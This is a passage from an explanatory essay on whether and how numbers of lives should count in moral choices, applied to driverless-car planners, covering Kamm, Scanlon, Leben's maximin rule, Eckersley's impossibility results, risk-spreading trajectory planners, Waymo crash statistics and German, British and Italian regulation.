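Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon looked for a reason to save more people that does not rely on adding up losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, so the five cannot combine their complaints into one large complaint. Scanlon therefore had a particular need for such a reason, and he adopted an argument that Kamm had developed.

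Suppose the doctor can use the drug to save either Ann or Bob. Their claims are equally strong, so he tosses a coin. Then Carol arrives, and the drug can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol. If he still tosses a coin, Carol can object that her life made no difference to his decision, although Ann's and Bob's did. To give her claim the same significance, he must let it break the tie. Ann cannot complain that he ignored her, because her claim balanced Bob's. When the choice is between five people and one, the one person's claim balances one of the five, and the other four are left unbalanced.

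The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected that this brings adding back in. Carol's claim is no stronger than Ann's, and it decides the outcome only because Bob's claim is already there. The objection seems right in that the doctor has to consider Bob and Carol together, even if he never says they suffer one big loss.

The argument also leaves room for a lottery, such as the one Jens Timmermann proposed in 2004. Every person gets an equal chance of being picked, and the doctor saves the winner and anyone else he can save along with the winner. Including Carol would raise her side's chance from 1/2 to 2/3, so she could no longer object that she made no difference, only that she made too little.

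With one person against five, the lottery saves the five with probability 5/6 and the one with probability 1/6. The expected number of deaths is therefore 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5, or about 1.67. The table compares the lottery with the alternatives and adds Taurek's case of one against fifty.

| Rule | Survival chance of the one, against five | Survival chance of each of the five | Expected deaths, one against five | Expected deaths, one against fifty |
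|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 25.5 |

The weighted lottery and the coin both give everybody some chance of being saved, but the lottery leads to far fewer deaths on average. As the larger group grows, the average number of deaths approaches two with the lottery and rises without limit with the coin. But when the choice is between fifty people and one, a doctor using the lottery would still let the fifty die in one draw out of 51.

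A self-interested person with an equal chance of being any of the six would choose neither the lottery nor the coin. She would survive 83% of the time if the doctor always saved the five, 72% of the time with the lottery and 50% of the time with the coin. The islanders reasoned the same way, and this reasoning seems to deserve more weight for a public rule than for a single private choice.

### Losses of similar size

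Someone who counts lives need not count every smaller benefit too. Suppose the drug can save either Ann or Bob, and saving Bob would leave a few drops to cure Carol's sore throat. Kamm used a case like this to argue that some benefits are too small to break a tie between two lives. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is trapped in a television station and getting painful electric shocks, and whose rescue would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thought the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

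These cases suggest adding up people's losses only when each is close enough in size to the largest loss at stake. Five deaths would then outweigh one, but no number of annoyed viewers would outweigh Jones's pain.

Parfit examined a principle of this kind, that we should save one person from a great harm rather than any number of people from much smaller harms. He suspected that many people who find it attractive really want to help whoever is worst off. To separate the two ideas, he asked whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind or any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but the blind people are already worse off. Anyone who would help the blind people does not accept the principle in every case.

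In another of Parfit's cases, many people were in agony yesterday and face minor pain today, while one person had minor pain yesterday and faces agony today. Over the two days, she would be no worse off than they are, so someone who would still spare her the agony, however many others there are, needs a reason other than her being worse off. Parfit suggests that her claim might be more urgent even though the many minor pains would be the worse outcome. Someone who accepts this can still think that numbers count when the harms are equal.

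The two drug plans are a problem for the limited view because the choice between them depends on where somebody sets the cut-off for counting a benefit, which the patients' records don't determine. Choosing the equal plan would lower one patient's risk by 0.6, and choosing the unequal plan would lower each of the other five patients' risks by 0.2. If the software adds only benefits at least half as large as the largest one, it leaves out the five smaller benefits and chooses the equal plan. If a quarter is enough, the five benefits add up to 1.0, which is more than 0.6, and it chooses the unequal plan.

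Avoiding sums altogether can lead to circular rankings. In an example from *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012), one outcome gives Tom, Dick and Harriet utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 1 and 2. An impartial observer would naturally call the two equally good, since they differ only in who gets what. But a rule that minimises the largest individual loss ranks the second higher, because Tom would lose 2 under the first and nobody would lose more than 1 under the second. The same rule ranks (2, 3, 1) above (3, 1, 2), and then (1, 2, 3) above (2, 3, 1).

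### Why saving more people does not license killing

Even completely refuting Taurek's argument would not show that a car may swerve into one person to save five. In the drug case, nobody has a prior right to the drug, and whoever goes without it dies of an illness. The doctor fails to save somebody but does not kill anyone.

In Taurek's own example, six patients have the same needs and the drug could save five of them, whether or not it belongs to David. Yet Taurek says that if it does belong to David, the five would be murderers if they attacked him and took it. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, we can't explain by the numbers why taking it from him would be murder. One can think both that a doctor with a spare dose must save the five and that the five must leave David's dose alone. Foot combined these views when she gave the scarce drug to the five but forbade making a serum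 from one man's body.

Rewards A and B illustrate the same point numerically. Both add up deaths, but B also penalizes redirecting harm onto someone. In the drug case, neither option redirects harm, so both rewards are higher if the doctor saves the five. The two rewards favor different choices in the car case only because of B's extra penalty, and no argument about adding up deaths determines the size of that penalty. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, goes further, arguing that even people who would divert the trolley have good reason to oppose automated vehicles that swerve in such dilemmas.

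In a 2021 proposal from business ethics, Tobey Scharding compared four rules for driverless cars: kill fewer people, protect the passengers, show equal concern for everyone's survival, and recognize everyone's interests. She thought that killing a group only because it is smaller disrespects the humanity of the people in it. Her "recognize everyone's interests" algorithm chooses whom to kill by a lottery that will probably, but not certainly, pick the smaller group.

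If the lottery's odds follow group size, a car with five people ahead and one at the side would swerve five times out of six, and the expected number of deaths would be about 1.67. The lottery answers the complaint that the lone person never had a chance. But she was in no danger until the car turned, and she could object that nobody had the right to enter her in the draw. A fair lottery is a good way to share out a drug that no one owns, but it is much less clear that a lottery can make it permissible to kill someone who would otherwise have been safe.

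### Leben's Rawlsian car

Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) applies John Rawls's maximin rule to crashes. The rule is to make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls, a political philosopher, argued that people would agree to it if they did not know their own position in society. Leben's car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action and applies maximin to those probabilities.

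*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives a worked example. Four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes but stays on course, it will hit them, and each will have a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger will have a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car does not hit has a 0.99 chance.

| Action | Passenger | Each of four pedestrians | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
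|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The car brakes because this raises the lowest chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.05, even though braking would kill almost three more people on average than swerving. If the pedestrians' chance in a collision were 0.01 and the passenger's were 0.05, the car would swerve. A real car probably couldn't estimate these chances accurately enough to tell the two situations apart.

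When two actions have the same lowest chance of survival, the car sets the tied figures aside and compares the rest. In the case of one against five, where somebody is certain to die either way, the result depends on how many zeros the car removes. If it removes one zero from each side, the lowest remaining chance is 1 if it saves the five and 0 if it saves the one, so it saves the five. If it removes every zero at once, only ones remain on both sides, and it chooses at random. Economists call the version that removes one figure at a time leximin.

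One obvious objection to Leben's rule is that it rewards people for being easy to kill, much as Goodall's car would hit the motorcyclist with the helmet. Leben thinks few people would give up their protection, because such dilemmas are rare and precautions help in every other situation. Another objection is that the verdict about the four pedestrians is absurd. Leben replies that any moral rule will have some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but some rules have many more such results than others.

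The philosopher Geoff Keeling raised a more basic objection in 2018. Rawls's bargainers divide primary goods, which are things people want whatever else they want. Survival may be a primary good, but a *probability* of survival is not obviously one. Leben's bargainers are therefore choosing between gambles, and maximin is a strange rule for making that choice.

Keeling's argument relies on a standard condition on rational choice, the Archimedean property. It implies that if you prefer a good outcome to a mediocre one, and the mediocre one to a terrible one, you should accept some tiny risk of the terrible outcome to get the good one instead of the mediocre one. Maximin can rule this out however small the risk. Suppose one action gives 999 people a 0.99 chance of survival and one person a 0.01 chance, while another gives all 1,000 people a 0.02 chance. Maximin requires the second action, so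 about 980 people die instead of about 11.

Self-interested people would probably not agree to that. In the example with the passenger, someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would survive 79% of the time if the car swerved and 24% of the time if it braked. The economist John Harsanyi had used similar reasoning to argue that such people would maximise average utility, which in these cases means minimising expected deaths. Rawls disagreed, partly because his bargainers do not know how likely they are to end up in each position, but that reason is weaker in a crash with five known positions. Parfit also notes that Rawls would not have applied maximin to individuals.

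The person who fares worst in a crash may not be the worst off overall. Parfit argues that fairness depends on whose whole life goes worst, which a car's cameras cannot detect. *Towards Just AI Systems* makes a related point about institutions, that satisfying maximin within each system does not guarantee that society as a whole satisfies it.

Leben (2019) defends the rule in *Ethics for Robots*. He distrusts training on human judgments because people favour their relatives, neglect distant strangers and have often approved of slavery and torture. He thinks morality evolved to solve the practical problem of how self-interested creatures can cooperate, and that some solutions are objectively better than others, as some bridge designs are. If he is right, engineers would have a measure of success that did not depend on opinion. But they would first have to accept that the right choice in a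 crash is the one that follows from the best solution to problems of cooperation, and simulations of cooperation cannot establish that. Leben allows that readers who reject the connection with ethics can treat his subject as "cooperation for robots".

Others doubt that any one theory should decide. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, use a different part of Rawls's work, his account of how citizens with incompatible but reasonable moral views can live under the same laws. They argue that a democracy cannot justify a rule for cars by appealing only to utilitarianism or any other complete moral doctrine. It has to find the rule that best fits the commitments all reasonable citizens share. This is a sensible test of legitimacy, though citizens who share a commitment to equal concern may still split over the two drug plans.

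Simulations could at least inform that argument. Goldhill's *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars* describes a project by Nicholas Evans and colleagues to write programs based on several ethical theories and compare what each would do in trolley cases. Evans didn't take a side between the theories. He pointed out that two programs might save the same number of people, but one might kill mostly people over 50 and the other mostly people under 30.

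### Eckersley's case for uncertainty

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no formula is satisfactory for some decisions. He relies on results in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. If he is right, there may be no formula that settles the dispute between the sum and the worst-off rule.

One of these results, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts from four conditions that each seem reasonable. They lead round in a circle:

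1. Take a population of very happy people. Make them all slightly happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This does not make things worse.
2. Now replace everyone with an equally large population in which all are equally well off, at a level just above that of the added people. If enough people were added, the equal population is at least as good.
3. Raise everybody's welfare a little more, so that their lives are still barely worth living. This is better.
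4. But some very happy population is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, however large. Suppose it was the one we started with.

Together, the first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original one, which contradicts the fourth. No reward function can satisfy all four, because it gives each outcome a single score, and the final population's score cannot be both higher than the original's and not higher.

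Eckersley argues that learning from people does not help. A supervisor who compares the populations two at a time may endorse every step, but a system that turns her answers into one score must then contradict at least one of them. Mixing several objectives does not work either, because a formula that weights total and average welfare sensibly today could ignore the average almost completely if the population grew much larger.

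The theorem has less force in a trolley case, because it concerns choices that affect who will exist, and both drug plans involve the same six patients. Adding up their risks gives a ranking that never goes in a circle, however many plans are compared. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts arise between other goals, such as freedom and fairness. He also thinks that trolley cases get too much attention in discussions of self-driving cars, and is more concerned about weapons, medical software and systems that advise courts.

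Eckersley proposes building the uncertainty into the machine's objective. One version uses a partial order, in which two outcomes can be ranked, equal or unranked. Leaving outcomes unranked differs from being indifferent between them, as Flanigan and Si's respondent knew when she had to choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers. Eckersley proves that the machine must leave at least two steps in such a circle unranked, because if it left only one, the other steps would together determine it.

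The other version gives probabilities, such as 70% that one outcome is better. Any consistent ranking must break at least one of the four steps above, so the probabilities of breaking each step add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle with *n* steps, at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

The hospital's software could use a partial order that ranks one plan above another only when it is better by both the sum and the worst-off rule. If a new plan gave all six patients a risk of 0.2, it would have 1.2 expected deaths and a highest risk of 0.2. It would beat both original plans on both counts, so the software could choose it without help. The software could not rank the two original plans against each other, and could refer that choice to a doctor.

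Eckersley suggests that an uncertain machine might also search for a better option, choose at random or do nothing, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Asking for help suits a hospital, where somebody usually has time to answer, but there is no time for it when a car's brakes fail. If the car does nothing, it stays on course.

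## Managing risk on the road

A driverless car chooses many times a second how fast to go and how much room to leave, and each choice slightly changes the chance that somebody gets hurt. If its brakes work, it almost never has to choose between two certain deaths. Some researchers would therefore replace trolley cases with risk management, which compares options by how likely each bad outcome is and how bad it would be. Engineers would get some of the feedback that trolley cases lack, because they can count injuries on the road and everyone wants fewer of them.

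### How a car picks a path

Planning runs in a loop. The car's sensors detect nearby objects, and its software classifies them and predicts where they will go. A planner then generates many candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed for every point along it. It gives each trajectory a score that rises with danger, delay and discomfort, and the car starts to follow the one with the lowest score. A moment later, the planner begins again with new sensor readings.

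None of these inputs is certain. Goodall imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she would run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) that she will run into the road ahead of it. If it changes lanes, there is a 2% chance that another vehicle is already there. Comparing the two risks also depends on whether anyone could still brake in time and how bad each collision would be.

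Goodall takes a fuller example from a patent that Google obtained in 2015. A car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view, but the move carries some small risks. The patent multiplies the badness of each event by its probability:

| Event | Badness | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
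| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its current camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

The penalties add up to 8, so the car should move only if the better view is worth more than that. If it plans to turn right at the light, being in the wrong lane adds another 50. Engineers can check the probabilities against experience, but no traffic data could show whether hitting a pedestrian should count five times as much as being hit by an oncoming vehicle, as it does here, or fifty times. The numbers are only illustrations, though any working system would need similar ones.

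This method avoids a problem with ranked rules. Goodall discusses a proposed system that puts avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If another vehicle blocked its way, a car with these rules might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing it, even if braking would lead to only a gentle bump. A planner that multiplies badness by probability would brake.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, describes the mathematics that she expects driverless cars to use, a partially observed Markov decision process. A chess program can see the whole board, but a car has to work with a belief, meaning a probability for each state its surroundings might be in. It revises this belief with every observation. A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. In a standard form, the value of a belief b is:

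V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of [R(b, a) + γ × expected V(b′)]

R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward from action a, and b′ is the car's belief after the next observation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second term explains why slowing down near the pedestrian is often sensible. The car loses a little time, but half a second later it will have better evidence about whether she is going to cross. In a trolley case there is only one decision, so the second term disappears.

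### Where trolley cases stop fitting

Most objections to using trolley cases for cars concern what they leave out. A real driver usually has more than two options. Goodall suggests that in the tunnel problem the car could swerve as far as possible without hitting the wall, in case the child moves just enough to survive. It is also uncertain whether the child will die if the car stays on course, because experts can confidently predict the outcomes of only the most catastrophic crashes.

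Roff adds that a car makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what it can do next. She quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who pointed out that readers of trolley cases are rarely asked to consider what would happen if many people applied the same principle many times. A rule in a car's software is always applied many times. Roff also doubts that training on simulated trolley cases would help, because "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

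The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids drew similar contrasts in 2016. Thomson's bystander is one person who must decide on the spot, whereas carmakers, regulators and others can plan a car's responses together, long before any crash. Discussions of trolley cases usually set aside legal and moral responsibility, but a carmaker cannot. The bystander also knows the outcome of each choice, while the people who program a car have to work with risks.

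Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that a car could hardly get into a trolley case. It would have to lose so much control that a collision was unavoidable, yet keep enough to choose whom to hit. A car whose brakes fail while its steering still works would meet both conditions, so trolley cases are possible, but his argument is a good reason to expect very few of them. He thought ethicists should instead study mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic.

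Roff goes too far when she suggests that there is no real problem even in principle. She argues that a car that minimises harm will save the five, and that a car that respects rights is not allowed to kill anyone. But people disagree about which of these cars to build, and there are options in between. Reward B, for instance, permits a swerve when enough people are ahead of the car.

The other objections are strong against the trolley problem as a description of driving, but they do not show that the moral choice disappears when outcomes are probable rather than certain.

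### Ordinary driving moves risk around

Goodall's best example of this is another Google patent, from 2014. It describes a driverless car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To make the road safer overall, the driverless car moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because a collision with the small car would do less damage.

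As a hypothetical example, suppose the move reduces collisions with trucks from 3 to 2 per billion miles and increases collisions with small cars from 1 to 1.5. Nobody in a small car would notice the difference on a single trip. Over 100 billion miles, though, the move would prevent 100 collisions with trucks and cause 50 more with small cars. The total would fall, but the people in small cars would be worse off without having been asked.

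Following distance has the same effect. A car that leaves more room behind heavy vehicles, because hitting one is more dangerous, will have a larger share of its crashes with light vehicles. Light vehicles are often cheap, so the extra risk may fall mainly on people with low incomes. This can happen even if the engineers never thought about income.

Human drivers also shift risk onto each other, mostly without thinking. Someone who steers around a jaywalker accepts a small danger to herself to protect him. But drivers vary, and none drives enough for her habits to show up in the accident statistics. When a company puts the same habit into every car it sells, even a tiny imbalance in risk will eventually injure people who would otherwise have been safe.

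So risk management still has to compare people's losses, on every journey instead of once in a lifetime. It also makes the comparison easier to inspect, because after a crash investigators could ask for the car's calculations and see the weight given to each person's safety.

### A planner that spreads risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote a planner that makes these comparisons openly. For each candidate trajectory, it calculates a risk for every road user:

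risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

A neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go, and the planner works out how likely they are to collide with the car. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of a serious injury. It depends largely on how much a collision would change each road user's velocity. If A and B have masses m and speeds v, and collide at an angle α, the change for A is:

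Δv for A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. Her velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner converts these changes into harm using curves fitted to American crash records, one for people inside vehicles and one for people without that protection. By design, it ignores age, sex and property damage. Because danger varies along a trajectory, the planner uses the highest value at any point as each person's risk.

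The planner then rules out trajectories whose risk is above a maximum acceptable level. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind the cyclist. The limit cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. When every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and chooses by risk alone.

Each remaining trajectory gets a penalty that combines several principles. One term is the average risk, which ranks trajectories in the same order as the total risk would. An equality term measures how much people's risks differ. Another term, meant to protect the worst off, measures the greatest harm that anyone could suffer. Unlike Leben's maximin rule, this last term doesn't account for how likely the harm is.

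An invented example shows how the terms can favour different manoeuvres. A car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist as another car approaches. If the overtaking car passes close to the cyclist, it has a 0.4% chance of hitting him, which would cause a harm of 0.2 to him and 0.025 to the passenger. If it moves towards the centre line, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting him and a 0.1% chance of hitting the oncoming car, which would cause a harm of 0.4 each to the passenger and the other driver.

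| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk, per 10,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Cyclist's risk, per 10,000 | 8 | 2 |
| Other driver's risk, per 10,000 | 0 | 4 |
| Average risk, per 10,000 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Average difference between two people, per 10,000 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The average slightly favours passing close to the cyclist. Equality strongly favours the centre line, while the greatest possible harm favours staying away from that line. A harm of 0.4 would far outweigh risks of a few in 10,000, so Geisslinger and colleagues shrink the harm term by raising it to a power.

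The engineer still has to pick the power. If the three terms have equal weights and the power is 8, the weighted totals are 8.4 per 10,000 for passing close to the cyclist and 11.2 for the centre line, so the car gives the cyclist little room. If the power is 10 and the road, people and predictions stay the same, the totals are 8.3 and 5.7, so the car moves over.

Averaging also oddly makes the cyclist's safety count for less against a quicker journey when the street is busy. His risk of 8 adds about 2.7 to the average when there are three road users in the scene, but only about 0.27 when there are thirty. The limit on acceptable risk still gives him some protection.

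A further term discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. The planner calculates where each road user could legally go. A pedestrian who runs out where she shouldn't gets less weight in the average, but always some. Drivers always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles are heavy and fast. This might discourage people from stepping in front of driverless cars on purpose. But the researchers admit that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for her life.

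### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. Their planner gave each principle the same weight, except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

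They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard planner did. The ethical and selfish planners exposed the car itself to similar risks, but the ethical one was considerably safer for others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. It shifted some risk from other road users to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose.

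In the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. There were few crashes, so this may be chance. But the crashes are arguably a fairer test than the risk estimates that showed the improvement, because the planner uses the same kind of estimate to pick its path.

The simulations also could not show that equal weights are right. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the acceptable level of risk to a social consensus, and planned to study what users prefer. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between different road users' perspectives when minimising risk. The paper describes the ethics of driving as hard to define objectively, and therefore hard to measure and control.

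### Stronger and weaker claims

Ethical valence theory starts from the idea that every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) do not think machines can make moral decisions. They imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but people would rightly object, so its designers need to limit what it can do.

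A claim is stronger if the person would be hurt more badly. Designers can adjust this strength with a valence, which is a weight for the kind of road user involved. They can also choose a profile, which is a rule for settling conflicts between claims. One profile, the "risk-averse altruist", favours whoever has the highest valence unless this would put the passenger at risk of severe injury.

In one version, the car multiplies each person's expected harm by their valence and chooses the action with the lowest total. If staying on course would give a pedestrian an expected harm of 0.4 and swerving into a wall would give the passenger 0.5, the car stays on course when their valences are equal. It swerves if the pedestrian's valence is more than 1.25 times the passenger's. Another version also penalises unequal distributions of harm.

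A version based on Rawls also requires the car to keep obeying traffic law and not to endanger people who had no part in creating the danger, for example by driving onto the pavement. Within those limits, the car reduces the largest expected harm to any one person while trying to keep everyone else's below a danger threshold. If the person at the side of the road in the earlier example had nothing to do with the emergency, this car could not swerve into him however many people were ahead, just like a car trained on reward B with an infinite penalty.

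The same theory can therefore produce cars that swerve or cars that stay on course, depending on the profile. Evans and colleagues accept this because they want to offer a flexible tool that can match public expectations. They propose setting valences from studies of what people find acceptable, and mention age group, gender and type of road user as possible criteria. They say a valence should reflect things like vulnerability, not popularity, but the Moral Machine's results show how easily the two get mixed up.

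### Predicting injuries

A trolley case stipulates that whoever the vehicle hits will die. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) describes a steering system that predicts how badly each collision would hurt people. In its scenario, a car with two occupants can hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians. The car brakes hard either way, then steers towards the collision it predicts will do less harm, counting everyone equally.

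In the example, the car travels at 20 metres per second, the obstacles are 10 metres away, and braking reduces its speed by 5 metres per second every second. It hits them at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 10), or about 17.3 metres per second, which is 62 km/h. For the barrier, the system estimates how far the front of the car would crumple. The crumple zone is 59 cm deep, so the occupants are at low risk if the damage stops before that depth. For the pedestrians, the system uses records of past accidents at different speeds.

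This could eliminate many supposed dilemmas. Two people protected by a car's crumple zone may well survive a collision that would kill two people on foot. The car's earlier speed also matters a great deal. If it had been travelling at 12 metres per second instead of 20, the same braking would have reduced its speed on impact to about 6.6 metres per second (24 km/h). Choosing a lower speed before the emergency could easily matter more than choosing whom to hit.

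Vehicle damage and a pedestrian's injuries are not measured in the same units. Pickering and Burnham use fuzzy logic to convert both to a common cost. Fuzzy logic allows a value to belong partly to one category, such as low severity, and partly to the next, but someone has to decide where those categories lie.

More accurate predictions can also conflict with equal treatment. According to figures Goodall cites, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, and a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man. A car that used these facts to minimise expected deaths would tend to hit young men, just as it would hit the motorcyclist wearing a helmet. Pickering and Burnham hold age constant to keep their model simple, while Geisslinger and colleagues exclude it on principle. Both planners make less accurate predictions as a result, but the trade-off seems worthwhile.

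### What crash records can settle

Driverless cars now cover enough miles for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares its crashes with Waymo's estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

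| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The comparison requires adjustment because human drivers often don't report crashes. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of the crashes that cause an injury. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, where the reduction is even larger, so the correction cannot explain the whole difference.

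An outside check supports the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

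Waymo's cars outperformed human drivers most where they had the most control. The study *Rise of the machines* found that their rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% lower than that of human drivers, while their rate of being rear-ended was only 40% lower.

With records like these, engineers can change how a car approaches junctions, count the injuries and find out whether the change helped. But the feedback becomes scarce as the cars get safer. With three serious crashes in 271 million miles, Waymo could hardly use serious crashes alone to tell whether last month's software was better than this month's. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have only about three over the same distance.

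The records also leave out much of the information needed for a rule about trolley cases. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, partly because the federal reports do not give the number of people hurt at each level of severity. A crash that kills one person therefore counts the same as one that kills four. An engineer could not calculate even reward A from these reports.

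Better records would solve that problem, but not the problem of how to divide the risk. Suppose a company tries three settings and counts the injuries over the same distance:

| Setting | Passengers injured | Pedestrians and cyclists injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Z | 8 | 9 | 17 |

Z is better than X for both groups, so the company can drop X without weighing one group against the other. Z causes fewer injuries than Y overall, but it injures more than twice as many pedestrians and cyclists. Driving another billion miles would make all six counts more precise but wouldn't show whether Y or Z is better.

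There is a case for Y. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Goodall cites, recommends asking whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it and whether they had any say in it. Passengers choose to ride and get a journey in return, while a pedestrian may get nothing. But passengers may avoid a car that puts their safety second, as surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggested, and more of them might then drive themselves.

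So far, Waymo's figures look much more like the move from X to Z. Injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and airbags went off in Waymo's own cars 95% less often than would be expected from human driving. When every group is safer than it was with human drivers, people are arguing over how to share the gain, which is less painful than deciding whom to sacrifice. The choice could become harder once the easy improvements run out.

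### What the law requires

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, automated cars should be on the road only if they cause less harm than human drivers, and they must put human life before animals and property. The commission thought that a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

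Its ninth rule, on unavoidable accidents, forbids distinguishing between people by personal features or setting one victim off against another. Programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable under the rule, but people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. A planner could therefore aim for fewer injuries overall, but if the person at the side of the road counts as uninvolved, the car may not swerve into him to save five.

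Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving turned some of this into law. It added a section to the Road Traffic Act that requires such cars to have a system for avoiding accidents. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics, which rules out valences for age or gender. But the section does not mention the number of people at risk or how much risk a car may shift from its passengers to a cyclist, so engineers still have to choose the weights in a planner like Geisslinger's.

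Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. These should aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without them. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. Crash records can show whether cars meet these aims, but in the example above, Y and Z might both meet them.

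Italy's reform mostly concerns responsibility, judging by *Se il volante passa all'intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?*, an opinion column in the regional newspaper Giornale di Brescia. The government approved a draft highway code on 13 October 2026 that defines automated and fully automated vehicles for the first time. It also creates the role of "controllore", or controller, who must step in during emergencies and is responsible for the vehicle even while it drives itself. The column points out that deciding who is responsible for a crash does not determine who may choose the car's principles beforehand. A controller could be held responsible for hitting a cyclist even though the manufacturer decided how much room the car gives cyclists.

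## What trolley cases can test in a machine

Crash records can show that a car is safe, but developers who want to show that a machine is ethical have usually given it a trolley case. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found that the trolley problem was the most popular test in the field. If a program resolved the dilemma in a particular way, its developers took this as a sign that they had successfully built ethics into it.

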